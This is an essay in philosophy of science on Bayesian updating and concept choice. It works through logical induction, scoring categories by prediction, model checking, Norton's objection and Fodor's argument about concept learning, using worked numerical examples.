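This is a good defence of conditionalization, but it leaves the difficult part outside the formula. Before the convert can apply the formula, she has to understand her experience, perhaps with a concept she didn't have the day before. Williamson's method had a similar gap, because someone had to supply the links between the old and new vocabularies. Dormandy can fairly say that the formula was never meant to interpret experiences or link vocabularies, but a critic can just as fairly respond that doing so is part of being rational.

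Van Fraassen's view also has a problem, because it needs something other than a rule to separate a rational conversion from a whim, and its ban on flawed policies excludes very little. Kvanvig thinks the position faces a fatal dilemma because reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that further information can undo an inference that was good when someone made it.

### A rule whose results nobody can foresee

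So far, the agents who escape the Dutch book are those who don't know how they will change their minds. That may suit a juror, but it looks useless to someone designing a machine, since a program is a rule. The AI researcher Abram Demski takes up this problem in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), which includes an imaginary dialogue where an orthodox Bayesian argues to Jeffrey that any formula for updating is predictable, and so must be conditionalization or something very close to it.

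Demski answers that an agent can follow a definite rule without being able to foresee its results, because the only way to learn the outcome of a long computation may be to carry it out. He can already say that if little green men stepped out of a flying saucer in his garden, he would believe he was hallucinating. But if someone showed him a convincing proof that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), he would have to think hard before he knew what to believe. He calls this second kind of change a fluid update.

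In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski (2021) explains why even a Bayesian might welcome such a change, although Bayesians tend to assume that nobody can gain information without observing something. The person who is unsure about 8,051 can trust the credences that a reliable factoring program would give her, and prefer them to her own, without knowing what they are. The standard theory can't account for this by treating the program's output as another observation, because "8,051 = 83 × 97" is true in every possible situation. The axioms therefore give it a credence of 1 from the start, and conditionalizing on something that already has a credence of 1 changes nothing.

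Demski argues that changing one's mind back and forth forever proves one irrational, though no single change does. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and gives each 0.5. In fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so her credence in it returns to 0.5 whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. With a fair coin, this will almost surely happen infinitely many times. A bettor can buy a bet on the second hypothesis from her for 40 cents when her credence is 1/3, sell it back for 60 cents when it reaches 2/3, and repeat.

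She conditionalizes correctly on every toss and isn't vulnerable to a Dutch book in the usual sense. She is certain that the coin isn't fair, so she gives credence 0 to the possibility that her opinions will swing forever. Demski would let her notice the swings and stay near 0.5, even though neither of her hypotheses explains them. The statistician in Popper's game of red or blue needed the same freedom, since she could have seen that her predictions were going wrong before she had any idea of the hidden score.

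### A market in sentences

Demski's idea is harder to dismiss because *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that works this way, at least in theory. It assigns credences to all the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and improves them by computing for longer.

The program works like a stock market. Each sentence has shares that are worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of a share each day is the program's credence in the sentence that day. A separate deductive process outputs proved sentences, a few more each day. The traders are programs that read past and present prices and place orders. A trader may run for longer each day, but its total running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

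A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that computes reasonably fast can exploit it. This is a weaker requirement than immunity to Dutch books. A Dutch book can rely on any logical fact the agent has overlooked, however hard it is to discover, so only an agent who knew every logical truth would be safe.

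Suppose shares in a sentence cost 40 cents and shares in its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that...") cost 50. Both must pay the same amount. One simple trader buys a number of shares in the cheaper sentence equal to the price difference in dollars, here a tenth of a share, and sells the same number in the more expensive one. It spends 4 cents, receives 5, and takes no risk. If the gap stayed open, the trader would make a cent a day forever, so the market has to close it.

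Other traders look for statistical patterns. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, about a tenth of the sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" will be true, but nobody can quickly tell which. A trader could profit by selling shares in them at 30 cents, so their price must approach 10 cents long before the deductive process reaches those digits.

It isn't obvious that suitable prices exist. For example, the sentence "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders want to buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they want to sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The program merges the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices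 at which this combined trader would not trade.

The researchers prove from this one criterion that each price converges to a limit, that the limiting prices obey the probability axioms, and that the market learns its own current prices. It also learns to trust its later credences more than its present ones, though in a slightly weaker sense than the reflection principle requires. These results bear on Negarestani's third problem because they show that an inductive system can form accurate beliefs about itself without paradox.

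But the researchers call the program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, which they admit may be very long. It also uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions are worth working on.

### Who settles the bets?

Logical induction answers part of the fixed-meaning objection. It shows that a Bayesian-style agent, even one that is a program, can change its mind without waiting for new evidence. The published theorems play a role rather like that of observations, but prices also change because traders finish their calculations and new traders join. Logical inductors also don't get stuck at credences of zero. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any one day, but a sentence priced at 0 one day can have a positive price the next.

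All this takes place in one formal language, which the designers choose before trading starts. A sentence that enters the market late can only combine symbols the language already has. Many new concepts could still enter as definitions, because the language of arithmetic can describe any computer program, including one that sorts stones from their measurements.

The more serious restriction is on how shares pay out. To adapt the market to gemstones, someone would have to connect the word "jade" to actual stones and supply a process that publishes verdicts about them. A trader could bet on those verdicts, but it couldn't propose that the word should cover only jadeite from now on. The process also never withdraws a sentence it has published. If the designers made the Newtonian rule about mass an axiom, the rule's price would have to approach $1, however many measurements contradicted it. Lakatos's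 machine would have become much better at mathematics, but someone would still need to reprogram it.

The designers could avoid this problem by giving the market separate terms for the old and new meanings, as Williamson's bridge language does. The market could then learn that there are nine planets-old and eight planets-new, and price both sentences correctly. But because both prices would be correct, no trader could profit from the fact that astronomers find one classification more useful than the other.

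## Can the choice of concepts itself be made by Bayesian reasoning?

Bayesians can offer astronomers a reason to prefer one meaning of "planet" to another. People who use a concept expect some things more than others, so they can score the concept by how much probability it led them to assign to what then happened. Astronomers could compare the scores of two classifications as they would for any two hypotheses.

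### Twenty berries

A forager has picked ten blue berries and ten red ones, and a laboratory tells her which are edible. She considers two schemes: lumping, which treats all the berries as one kind with a single unknown rate of edibility, and splitting, which treats blue and red berries as two kinds, each with its own unknown rate. Since she knows nothing about these rates, she uses a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over every value from 0 to 1. If s of the n berries tested so far from a kind were edible, her credence that the next one of that kind is edible is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as in the game of red or blue. To score a scheme, she multiplies the probabilities it gave to each result as it came in.

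Suppose the laboratory tests the blue berries first and finds them all edible, then finds that none of the red ones are. Under splitting, the blue results get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. The red results also multiply to 1/11, so the probability of all twenty results is 1/121. Lumping does equally well on the blue berries, but after them the forager is 11/12 confident that the first red berry is edible. The finding that it is inedible therefore gets a probability of only 1/12, the next red result gets 2/13, and so on up to 10/21 for the last. Under lumping, the probability of all twenty results is 1/3,879,876.

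For any kind, the score is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the results. The table compares this first case with one in which five berries of each colour are edible.

| Edible berries | Score of lumping | Score of splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blue, 0 red | 1 in 3,879,876 | 1 in 121 | Splitting wins by about 32,000 to 1 |
| 5 blue, 5 red | 1 in 3,879,876 | 1 in 7,683,984 | Lumping wins by about 2 to 1 |

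Splitting scores lower in the second case because it requires estimating two rates from ten berries each, while lumping requires estimating one rate from twenty. The score therefore penalizes a useless distinction without a separate rule favouring simplicity. If the forager began with equal credence in the two schemes, the ratio of their scores gives the odds she should now accept. This is ordinary conditionalization, with the choice between concepts treated as a choice between hypotheses about berries.

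A third scheme shows that the score depends on the forager's prior expectations as well as her concepts. If she treats every berry as its own kind, she learns nothing from one berry about the next and gives each result a probability of 1/2. The probability of all the results together is then 1 in 1,048,576, almost four times what lumping gives in both cases. That doesn't mean each berry needs its own word. The scheme does well because half the berries happened to be edible, and a lumper who had expected a rate near 1/2 would have done about as well.

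Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi make the related complaint in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that an assumption can barely affect a model's estimates yet greatly change how the model compares with its rivals. Suppose the forager assumes that the average weights of blue and red berries differ by at most 10 grams, and she measures a difference of 0.3 grams. Had she allowed a difference of up to 1,000 grams, her estimate would still have been 0.3, but the score for splitting would have been 100 times lower. That drop would not overturn odds of 32,000 to 1 in favor of splitting, but it would overturn odds of 20 to 1.

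### Categories that answer to prediction

Zack Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, builds a general view of categories on this idea. Davis argues that a category is wrong to the extent that relying on it gives a worse "Bayes-score", meaning that people assign a lower probability to what they later observe. This is a reply to an imagined opponent who says that a list such as "salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins, trout" can't be wrong, so people may use "fish" for whatever they like. Ancient sailors' word for finned things that swim was reasonable because it correctly predicted a streamlined shape. But about 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, and someone who expected dolphins to lay eggs too would be mistaken.

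The opponent might reply that he can call dolphins fish and still predict that they bear live young. Davis answers with an example of two kinds of object, each with three measurements. The measurements of the first kind, called Foos, cluster around 1, 2 and 3, and those of the second kind cluster around 2, 4 and 6. The opponent announces that "Foo" now covers both kinds. He sees an object whose first measurement is 2, calls it a Foo, and correctly predicts 4 and 6. If he were reasoning from the wider category, he would have predicted its averages for the other two measurements, 3 and 4.5. So he must still be using the narrower concept and have changed only his word for it.

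This lets Bayesians say when redefining a word loses information. Nothing is lost as long as people keep the old distinctions in some other form. The loss occurs when listeners have only the word to go on. In another of Davis's examples, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand one. An applicant who knows the title knows the pay, so the title provides 0.918 bits of information about pay. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) If employers then give grand titles to half of the badly paid jobs, the title provides only about 0.25 bits.

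But a category can predict one thing perfectly and still be useless. In the story accompanying these figures, a factory worker gets the title "Vice President of Sorting" with the same duties, wage and supervisor as before. His boss points out that the title reliably predicts what his business card will say. Davis objects that a good category should predict many other things, and accepts that people's interests help determine which ones matter. A sequel, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), distinguishes between caring how well a model predicts certain data and caring about features of the model itself. On this view, people's interests determine which questions to ask but not what the answers are.

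That is persuasive for berries and job titles, but the score doesn't determine the whole choice of concepts. Better prediction gives the forager no reason to care about edibility rather than pigment, and it doesn't fully explain why she needs kinds at all. If she records seven yes-or-no features of each berry, there are 128 possible combinations, and a complete table of their probabilities could represent every pattern that any set of kinds could. If she instead uses two kinds, with features that are independent within each kind, she needs only fifteen numbers, one for how common the first kind is and seven for each kind. She can learn fifteen numbers from fewer berries, which improves the score. They are also easier to remember and quicker to use, but the score doesn't measure those advantages.

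### Does every comparison need a wider language?

The forager compared her schemes in a language that already contained "berry", "blue", "red" and "edible". Critics object that every such comparison needs a language wide enough to express both schemes and the data, and that the comparison does not test that language. Suppose she learns that some red berries are safe after cooking and starts to doubt the word "edible". She can consider replacing it with "edible raw" and "edible cooked", but to score the change she needs to describe the results in other terms, such as whether people who ate the berries fell ill within a day, and she may later doubt the word "ill" as well.

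She can't avoid this by describing the results in each scheme's own terms. A scheme whose only description was "it was a berry" would give every result a probability of 1 and get a perfect score. She can compare scores only when the schemes predict the same results under the same description, so part of the language has to stay fixed during the comparison.

The forager doesn't have to show that "edible" is the best word before she can trust her result. Her odds of 32,000 to 1 are conditional on her present vocabulary, just as credences in one of Shimony's inquiries are conditional on its list of hypotheses. The regress would be vicious if she first had to show that "edible" was the best word, then that the language in which she showed this was the best language, and so on, because she would never get as far as avoiding the red berries. Instead, she can examine any word when she has reason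 to doubt it, as an engineer can check one thermometer against another without first checking every thermometer.

For a modest Bayesian, the regress is endless but not vicious. It is vicious for someone who wants a single calculation to settle every choice of concepts, because that calculation must use some language, and there would be nothing left to score that language against. Solomonoff's language of all computable patterns is the most ambitious candidate for that language, but its short-run results depend on which universal machine someone picks.

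### Scoring a concept does not produce it

The forager could score the split by colour because she had already thought of it. Perhaps a computer could supply the candidate splits. There are about 52 trillion ways to sort twenty berries into groups, and one of them puts all the blue berries in one group and all the red berries in another. A computer could in principle score them all.

Suppose, though, that the forager is colour-blind and has no record of the berries' colours. The program may still find the right grouping, since it separates the edible berries from the others. But she can't apply that grouping to the twenty-first berry, because she has no feature she can check to tell which group it belongs to. Machine learning programs often construct new features, such as weight divided by width, from the ones people already record, but they can't recover colour from records that contain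 no information about it.

A Bayesian may answer that a theory of rationality doesn't have to cover how people come up with ideas. A chemist can get a good idea from a dream, and her rationality depends on how she then tests it. Philosophers have long distinguished between how ideas are found and how they are tested. But this answer leaves out much of rationality, because people can also look for ideas in sensible or foolish ways.

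David Chapman (2013), in *Thinking about thinking*, describes an example from his artificial intelligence research. For his master's thesis he studied how a robot could plan a series of actions, such as stacking three coloured blocks in the right order when it can move only one at a time. He found a method that always worked, but he also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which computer scientists take to mean that no method solves it efficiently in every case. Yet people routinely manage everyday tasks that involve a series of actions. Chapman and his colleague Phil Agre spent about two years recording people doing ordinary activities, and concluded that researchers had posed the wrong problem. A cook making scrambled eggs rarely needs a complete plan, because she can see what is in the pan and what to do next.

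Bayesian reasoning can describe part of how Chapman and Agre reformulated the planning problem. People's everyday success was evidence against the hypothesis that acting well means solving that problem. But the new formulation came mostly from ethnomethodology, a method for describing how people organise their activities, and Chapman and Agre didn't use a score to decide to look there. For such searches, Chapman advises working through particular examples before attempting the general case, and suspecting the formulation if a problem seems too hard. A Bayesian could estimate from experience how often each piece of advice helps and follow the most promising. She would then be reasoning about how to invent concepts, but inventing them would still be a separate activity.

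### What statisticians do when a model fails

The Bayesian reply also assumes that people choose between models by comparing their probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi say that good Bayesian statisticians mostly don't. They fit a model using Bayes' theorem, then use the fitted model to simulate new data and see whether the simulations resemble the real thing. If y is the real data, θ stands for the model's unknown quantities and y_rep is a simulated set of the same size, the simulations come from

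p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

This averages the model's predictions over the values of θ that the data support. If the real data differ greatly from the simulations, the statistician has reason to change the model, even if she has no alternative to compare it with.

Suppose the forager has never thought about colour and knows only that the laboratory reported ten edible berries in a row and then ten inedible ones. She fits the lumping model, simulates many batches of twenty, and counts how often the results in each batch switch between edible and inedible. Her real batch switched once, and only about one simulated batch in 1,900 switches as rarely as that. She can conclude that something is wrong with the lumping model, but not that colour is the distinction it lacks.

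Gelman and Shalizi describe a real case from American elections. Gelman and his colleagues began with a model of how income affects voting,

Pr(Republican vote) = logit⁻¹(a_s + b × income)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Each state s has its own starting level a_s, but the effect of income, b, is the same everywhere. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so the researchers gave each state its own income effect, b_s. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

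The new model also changed the meaning of an old term, as Gelman and Shalizi point out when they compare this kind of work with Kuhn's revolutions. The researchers coded income from −2 to 2, with 0 for the middle group. Suppose a is 0.4 for Mississippi and −0.3 for Connecticut. In the first model, Mississippi is 0.7 more Republican at every level of income, so a measures how Republican a state is. In the new model, if b is 0.5 in Mississippi and 0.1 in Connecticut, the difference is still 0.7 in the middle group, but it is 1.5 among the richest voters and −0.1 among the poorest. So a now measures only how Republican a state's middle-income voters are. This is a small, everyday change of meaning, and it came about because of a graph.

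Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who advises adding the further models and calculating again, much as Bayesians replied to Gillies. They call this "deeply unhelpful advice", because nobody can list every model that might be correct. Adding a catch-all doesn't solve the problem. Even if someone could work out how probable it makes the data, including it could change the other probabilities substantially.

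A better response is that the checks depend on alternatives more than they seem to. The forager could have counted anything in her simulations, such as edible berries in prime-numbered positions. She counted switches because she half suspected that order might matter, which is a vague hypothesis about what could be wrong. When the check failed, her credence in "something to do with order" rightly increased. De Canson's catch-alls allow for such credences. This account describes the forager's reasoning fairly well, but its probabilities are rough judgements she makes outside her model.

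Gelman and Shalizi still use Bayesian methods, but they object to the idea that updating probabilities is all there is to learning from data. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's position falsificationist Bayesianism, because it applies Bayes' theorem within a model and Popper's method of testing and rejection to the model as a whole.

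### Fruitfulness, and what "planet" is for

Other critics think that predictive success is too narrow a standard. In 1950 Carnap described explication, the procedure of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and its rules of use should be exact. It should also be fruitful, by which Carnap meant that it helps people state many general laws. He ranked simplicity last among these requirements. One of his examples was "fish". Zoologists replaced the old concept, which covered whales because they live in water, with a narrower one whose members have far more in common. In this case, fruitfulness is close to what Davis's score measures.

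Carnap's example of temperature is harder for a Bayesian. In the seventeenth century, investigators began to replace "warmer" and "colder" with readings on a scale, long before anyone had formulated the laws of thermodynamics that made temperature valuable, so they couldn't score the concept on those laws. They could have had a fairly high credence that exact measurement would lead to good laws, since it had done so in astronomy. That would have been a sensible reason to try it, though much less definite than a comparison of scores.

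Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not true or false. Chapman takes the same view of problem formulations. In *reasonable ontology*, he describes an ontology, a scheme of what kinds of things there are, as a tool for activities people care about. He calls revising such a scheme ontological remodelling. It is part of what he calls meta-rationality, which *In the Cells of the Eggplant* defines as using rational systems more effectively by examining how they relate to their surroundings.

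Chapman's main example is the 2006 redefinition of "planet". *Planetary alterity, solar cosmopolitics and the Parliament of Planets* explains that the International Astronomical Union's definition was a compromise between astronomers who cared what a planet is made of and others who cared how it moves. A planet has to orbit a star, be big enough for its own gravity to make it round, and dominate its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition. Chapman holds that no rational standard draws such boundaries, so people must draw them to suit their purposes. He also says it is widely understood that the 2006 definition is "stupid and useless". A reader commenting on *Ontological remodeling* finds this criticism hard to reconcile with Chapman's own position. The astronomers wanted to keep the old word roughly as it was and have a way to name new discoveries, so they picked a workable boundary, which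 looks like the pragmatism Chapman recommends.

A Bayesian can bring evidence to this dispute. The astronomer Steven Soter estimated in 2006 that each of the eight planets has at least 5,000 times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, whereas Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of everything else in its zone. That gap is wide enough that the third condition marks a real difference, which helps in predicting how bodies affect one another's orbits. Someone who wants to predict what a body's surface and interior are like may do better with a category that includes every round body.

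Neither score determines which category the word should name. Slater (2017), in *Pluto and the platypus*, denies that astronomers discovered that Pluto is not a planet. Finding more bodies of Pluto's size gave them a reason to exclude Pluto only if they already had a reason not to count the new bodies as planets. A Bayesian can weight predictions by how much each astronomer cares about them, then calculate which definition has the higher expected value for that astronomer. But the weights come from the astronomers' interests, which differed, and the International Astronomical Union chose a definition by vote.

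### Models that are nearly true

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo borrows an example from Chapman to argue against true-or-false propositions. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true in one sense but doesn't help a thirsty person.

Approximations cause a further problem. "The Earth is a sphere" is nearly true, and every point on the surface of a sphere is the same distance from its centre. It follows that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. Ngo therefore proposes that people judge whole models by how close they come to the truth. Newton's mechanics comes closer than Aristotle's, and general relativity comes closer still. Bayesian reasoning would then be a special case for when people already have all the relevant models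 and only one of them is exactly true.

Bayesians can deal with approximation by stating the margin of error. Every point on the Earth's surface is 6,371 kilometres from the centre, to within 25 kilometres, and that claim is true without qualification. They can also use probabilities to compare models that they know to be false. Suppose exactly half of a large crop of berries are edible, but the forager considers only two models, with rates of 0.4 and 0.7. If 50 of the first 100 berries she tests are edible, the result favours the first model by (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 790 to 1. She would be right to read this as credence that 0.4 is the better approximation, but badly wrong to read it as credence that the rate is 0.4.

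Gelman and Shalizi explain that, under fairly mild conditions, conditionalization concentrates credence on whichever available models come closest to the process that produces the data. This gives a Bayesian something like Ngo's degrees of truth. But closeness here means giving the data a high probability, and the closest model can still give poor estimates of the quantity a scientist cares about.

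Vagueness poses a different problem. Ngo gives the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. She may never have thought about whether that includes a future in which people have uploaded their minds to computers, or changed their genes so much that they are a new species. A Bayesian listener can spread credence over several things she might mean, and this will help him predict what she says next. But if nothing in her mind or in past usage settles the question, there is no hidden meaning for him to discover. When he asks her, she will have to decide what she means, and his credences don't tell her how to decide well.

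Ngo admits that he can't define the degrees of truth his alternative needs, so it is not yet a working method. Until someone defines them, scientists who accept his criticism have to compare models using probabilities or informal judgement.

### Norton: no logic of induction for every subject

Norton's objection applies to any formal system of induction, so replacing probabilities with graded truth wouldn't escape it. The argument runs:

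1. A logic of induction leads people to expect some things rather than others that are equally consistent.
2. It is therefore reliable only where the facts suit it.
3. No single fact makes one such logic suitable for every subject. Attempts to state one, such as "nature is uniform", have turned out either false or empty.
4. So no logic of induction is right for every subject.

Norton accepts Bayesian analysis where the facts support it, for example where a physical theory supplies the chances, and agrees that once someone has defined the space of possibilities, the rest is calculation. But defining that space involves choosing concepts, and the mathematician Richard von Mises gave an example in which, as with the lists of green stones, treating the possibilities evenly doesn't settle that choice. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that there is at least half as much wine as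 water and at most twice as much. If we spread credence evenly over the ratio of wine to water, which runs from 0.5 to 2, the probability that there is more water than wine is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the probability is 2/3.

Norton concludes that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. In that state, "more water than wine", "more wine than water" and every narrower claim about the mixture should have the same degree of support. Probabilities can't all be equal in this way, because the probability of a broad claim is the sum of the probabilities of the mutually exclusive narrower claims that make it up.

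One reply is to represent ignorance by a set of probability functions, some giving 1/3 and others 2/3. Norton thinks this uses probabilities to imitate a different logic. A subjective Bayesian can answer more simply by denying that the first step holds for the probability axioms alone. A prior, rather than the axioms, determines what to expect from the glass. This protects the axioms, but it concedes the point that matters for the choice of concepts, because the prior has to suit the subject.

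The forager needs such a prior too. Suppose she picked all the blue berries in the morning and all the red ones in the afternoon. Splitting the berries by time of picking then scores 1 in 121, the same as splitting by colour, so it also beats lumping them together by 32,000 to 1. She prefers colour because of what she already knows about plants. A Bayesian will put that knowledge in her prior, and Norton will call it a fact about berries that justifies the inference. She could also test the two splits against each other by picking a few red berries tomorrow morning and sending them to the laboratory.

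## Do machine learners get their meanings from their programmers?

The forager brought a lifetime's knowledge of plants to her berries, whereas a machine starts with whatever its programmers wrote. It does not necessarily follow that they also decide what its symbols mean, as one might conclude about Lakatos's inductive machine. Programmers could supply three different things. The first is the medium, the stock of basic symbols and operations from which the machine builds everything else. The second is the concepts that it builds. The third is whatever ties a symbol to the world, so that it stands for jade and not for quartz, or for nothing.

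### A model built by hand

In a small Bayesian program, the programmer supplies nearly everything. Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), gives the example of a friend called Elmo who has two bags of jellybeans. Bag A holds one black, one red and two yellow, and bag B holds two yellow. Elmo is equally likely to pick either bag, and he draws a yellow jellybean. The credence that he picked bag B should now be

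Cr(B | yellow) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If he puts the jellybean back and draws yellow twice more from the same bag, it rises to 8/9.

A programmer could write this as a Bayesian network with two variables, "bag" and "colour", and an arrow from the first to the second. She chooses the variables, lists their values and enters the probabilities. The program will never add a third bag or divide yellow into lemon and banana, however many jellybeans Elmo draws.

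But even here her code doesn't settle what the symbols stand for. Suppose a clinic copies the program and renames the bags as two diseases. Half the patients with disease A have a fever, and all the patients with disease B do. A patient with a fever comes in, and the program prints 2/3 again. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the people who type in the observations and act on the answers determine whether it is about sweets or patients.

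### Supplying a grammar

A programmer can supply a few basic terms and rules for combining them, and let the program generate hypotheses, instead of listing each one herself. If objects have four coloured lights, each on or off, there are 16 kinds of object and 65,536 ways to decide which kinds count as "blickets". A program with one term for each light, plus "and", "or" and "not", can express all of these concepts, although it may never examine more than a few dozen.

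Perfors distinguishes a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it could represent, from its explicit space, which contains the hypotheses it is considering. She compares the learner to an English typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter's latent space includes *The Tempest* but not a painting by Vermeer. The manufacturer made it possible to type *The Tempest* but did not write the play. A learner can test only the hypotheses in its explicit space, just as people can read, edit or burn only the documents that someone has typed.

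The latent space never grows, and Perfors argues that no learner could expand its own. Any explanation of how a learner adds a new hypothesis to its latent space has to describe some process, and everything that process could produce was already latent in a larger space. The only alternative is that new hypotheses appear for no reason. The argument applies to brains and neural networks as much as to Bayesian programs, because their structure also limits what they can represent. So having a latent space fixed by its designer is not a special defect of a Bayesian machine. The important questions are how large the space is and how strongly the prior favours some parts of it.

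### Fodor's circle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar observation to argue that nobody, human or machine, ever learns a concept. Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, lays out the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, you have to consider a hypothesis that involves it.
2. If you consider that hypothesis, you are already able to think thoughts that involve the concept.
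3. If you are able to think such thoughts, you already have the concept.
4. So you can't learn a concept by testing hypotheses.

Fodor thought there was no other way to learn a concept. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces how his conclusion became stronger. In 1975 he argued that learning can't increase what a mind is able to express. In 1981 he added that most concepts expressed by a single word, such as "carburetor", aren't built from simpler concepts and so must be innate in some sense. By 2008 he held that the idea of learning a concept was confused, though he allowed that people might acquire concepts through some process in the brain that isn't learning.

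Perfors considers Fodor's point true but trivial. If having a concept means being able to represent it, we have all our concepts from the start. If it means having the concept available to test and use, we acquire the concept when a hypothesis moves from the latent space to the explicit one. The parts the mind uses to build a concept needn't be concepts themselves, just as typewriter keys aren't documents.

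Deigan objects to the second step because doing something once doesn't show that you are able to do it. Someone who happens to draw number 58 from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls didn't have the ability to draw it. Many psychologists think that people generate hypotheses partly at random. If so, a learner could stumble on a hypothesis that she wasn't able to think of at will, test it, and acquire the concept by keeping it. This avoids the circle, but only for learners who depend on luck.

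In a more general reply, Rule and Piantadosi argue that people, like computers, can in principle carry out any computation. If concepts are computations, then people can in principle express every concept already, and learning one can't consist in gaining the power to express it. In practice, though, memory is limited. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once, for example, can't directly express a concept that needs six. But if it names each of two groups of three symbols, it can combine the two names, and so learn a concept it previously couldn't express within its limits.

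They also propose that having a concept is a matter of degree. Let T be the information needed to specify a concept, and R the part of it that a learner must still get from outside. Then

degree of possession = T − R

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. A plain word processor contains almost none of this information, since someone has to type the whole book. Another might have 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, so its user has to supply only the order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. The two programs can produce the same texts, but the second program's author put nearly all of *The Hobbit* into it.

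This is a better way to ask what a machine gets from its programmers. A program may be able to learn a concept even though its programmers put in no information about it, in which case the information has to come from the data. The programmers' contribution can even be negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people inclined to see events in Newton's terms may need more information to reach the concept of relativity than the concept itself contains.

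### Turning a phrase into a symbol

Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, tested whether people do name useful combinations in this way. They recruited 55 people online and analysed the 44 who finished and said they hadn't cheated. Participants saw the 16 objects with coloured lights, and those that belonged to a concept had bold outlines. They then had to pick out the members after the objects were shuffled, and try again until they made no mistakes. The researchers measured difficulty by the total time this took.

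Everyone learned six concepts in a row, starting with an easy one. Next, 23 people learned three concepts built on "exclusive or", such as "exactly one of the red and blue lights is on", while the 21 people in the control group learned three built on "and" and ordinary "or". Both groups then learned the same two test concepts. The colours in the table are only examples, because they varied from concept to concept.

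| Test concept | Shortest description with "exclusive or" | Shortest without it | Time, trained group | Time, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green is on, and so is exactly one of blue and red | 5 symbols | 9 symbols | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Green is on, and so is at least one of blue and red | 5 symbols | 5 symbols | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

The trained group needed about half as long for the first test concept and almost twice as long for the second. The researchers modelled this with a Bayesian learner whose grammar gives each rule a weight. The higher the weight, the more often the learner uses the rule. After each concept, the weights change:

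new weight = old weight + sum of P(d) × (number of times d uses the rule), over every description d that fits the concept

Every weight starts at 1 except the one for "exclusive or", which starts at about 0.0001. So the learner at first describes the concepts the long way, without "exclusive or". But descriptions that use it are so much shorter that they gain a little probability, which raises the weight and makes them more probable next time. This model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the trained group's learning times, compared with 73 per cent for a model with fixed weights. In the control group the two models did about equally well, at 72 and 71 per cent.

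The experiment shows that a few minutes of experience can change which concepts people find easy, but it is weaker evidence that people coined a new symbol. The modellers put "exclusive or" into the grammar themselves, and they interpret its growing weight as the chance that a learner without the symbol would add it. People who had just seen the pattern three times may simply have looked for it first. Even if they coined a symbol, it abbreviates something that "and", "or" and "not" could already express, just as the appraiser's word "hardstone" labelled a set already in her algebra.

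### Repairing a theory at sea

How does a learner find a hypothesis that nobody has written down for it? Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, describe Bayesian inference by itself as "pure selection" among hypotheses that are already there. Their example is a game in which a magic egg with stripes and spots touches a stick and changes its length. The rule is

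new length = old length × stripes − spots

A program that assembles rules at random from a small grammar has a 1 in 31,104 chance of producing this one on each attempt. The participants' guesses also used "and", "or" and "if", and the chance is far smaller with a grammar that includes those words.

Bramley and colleagues propose that people search locally. A learner makes small random changes to her current theory, usually keeping those that improve it and discarding those that make it worse. If she already has "length × stripes + spots", she has to change only one sign. She also stores pieces that have worked and uses them as building blocks later. The researchers compare this to a crew repairing its ship at sea, replacing some planks while the others keep it afloat. A modest Bayesian could make the same comparison for testing one word at a time.

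In one experiment, two groups of people saw the same six examples of the game in different orders, and the order made a large difference. In three of the examples the eggs had no spots, so the stick's length was multiplied by the number of stripes. Almost half of the group that saw these three first found the full rule, and the group predicted 45 per cent of new cases correctly. Nobody in the group that saw the other three first found the rule, and that group predicted 22 per cent correctly.

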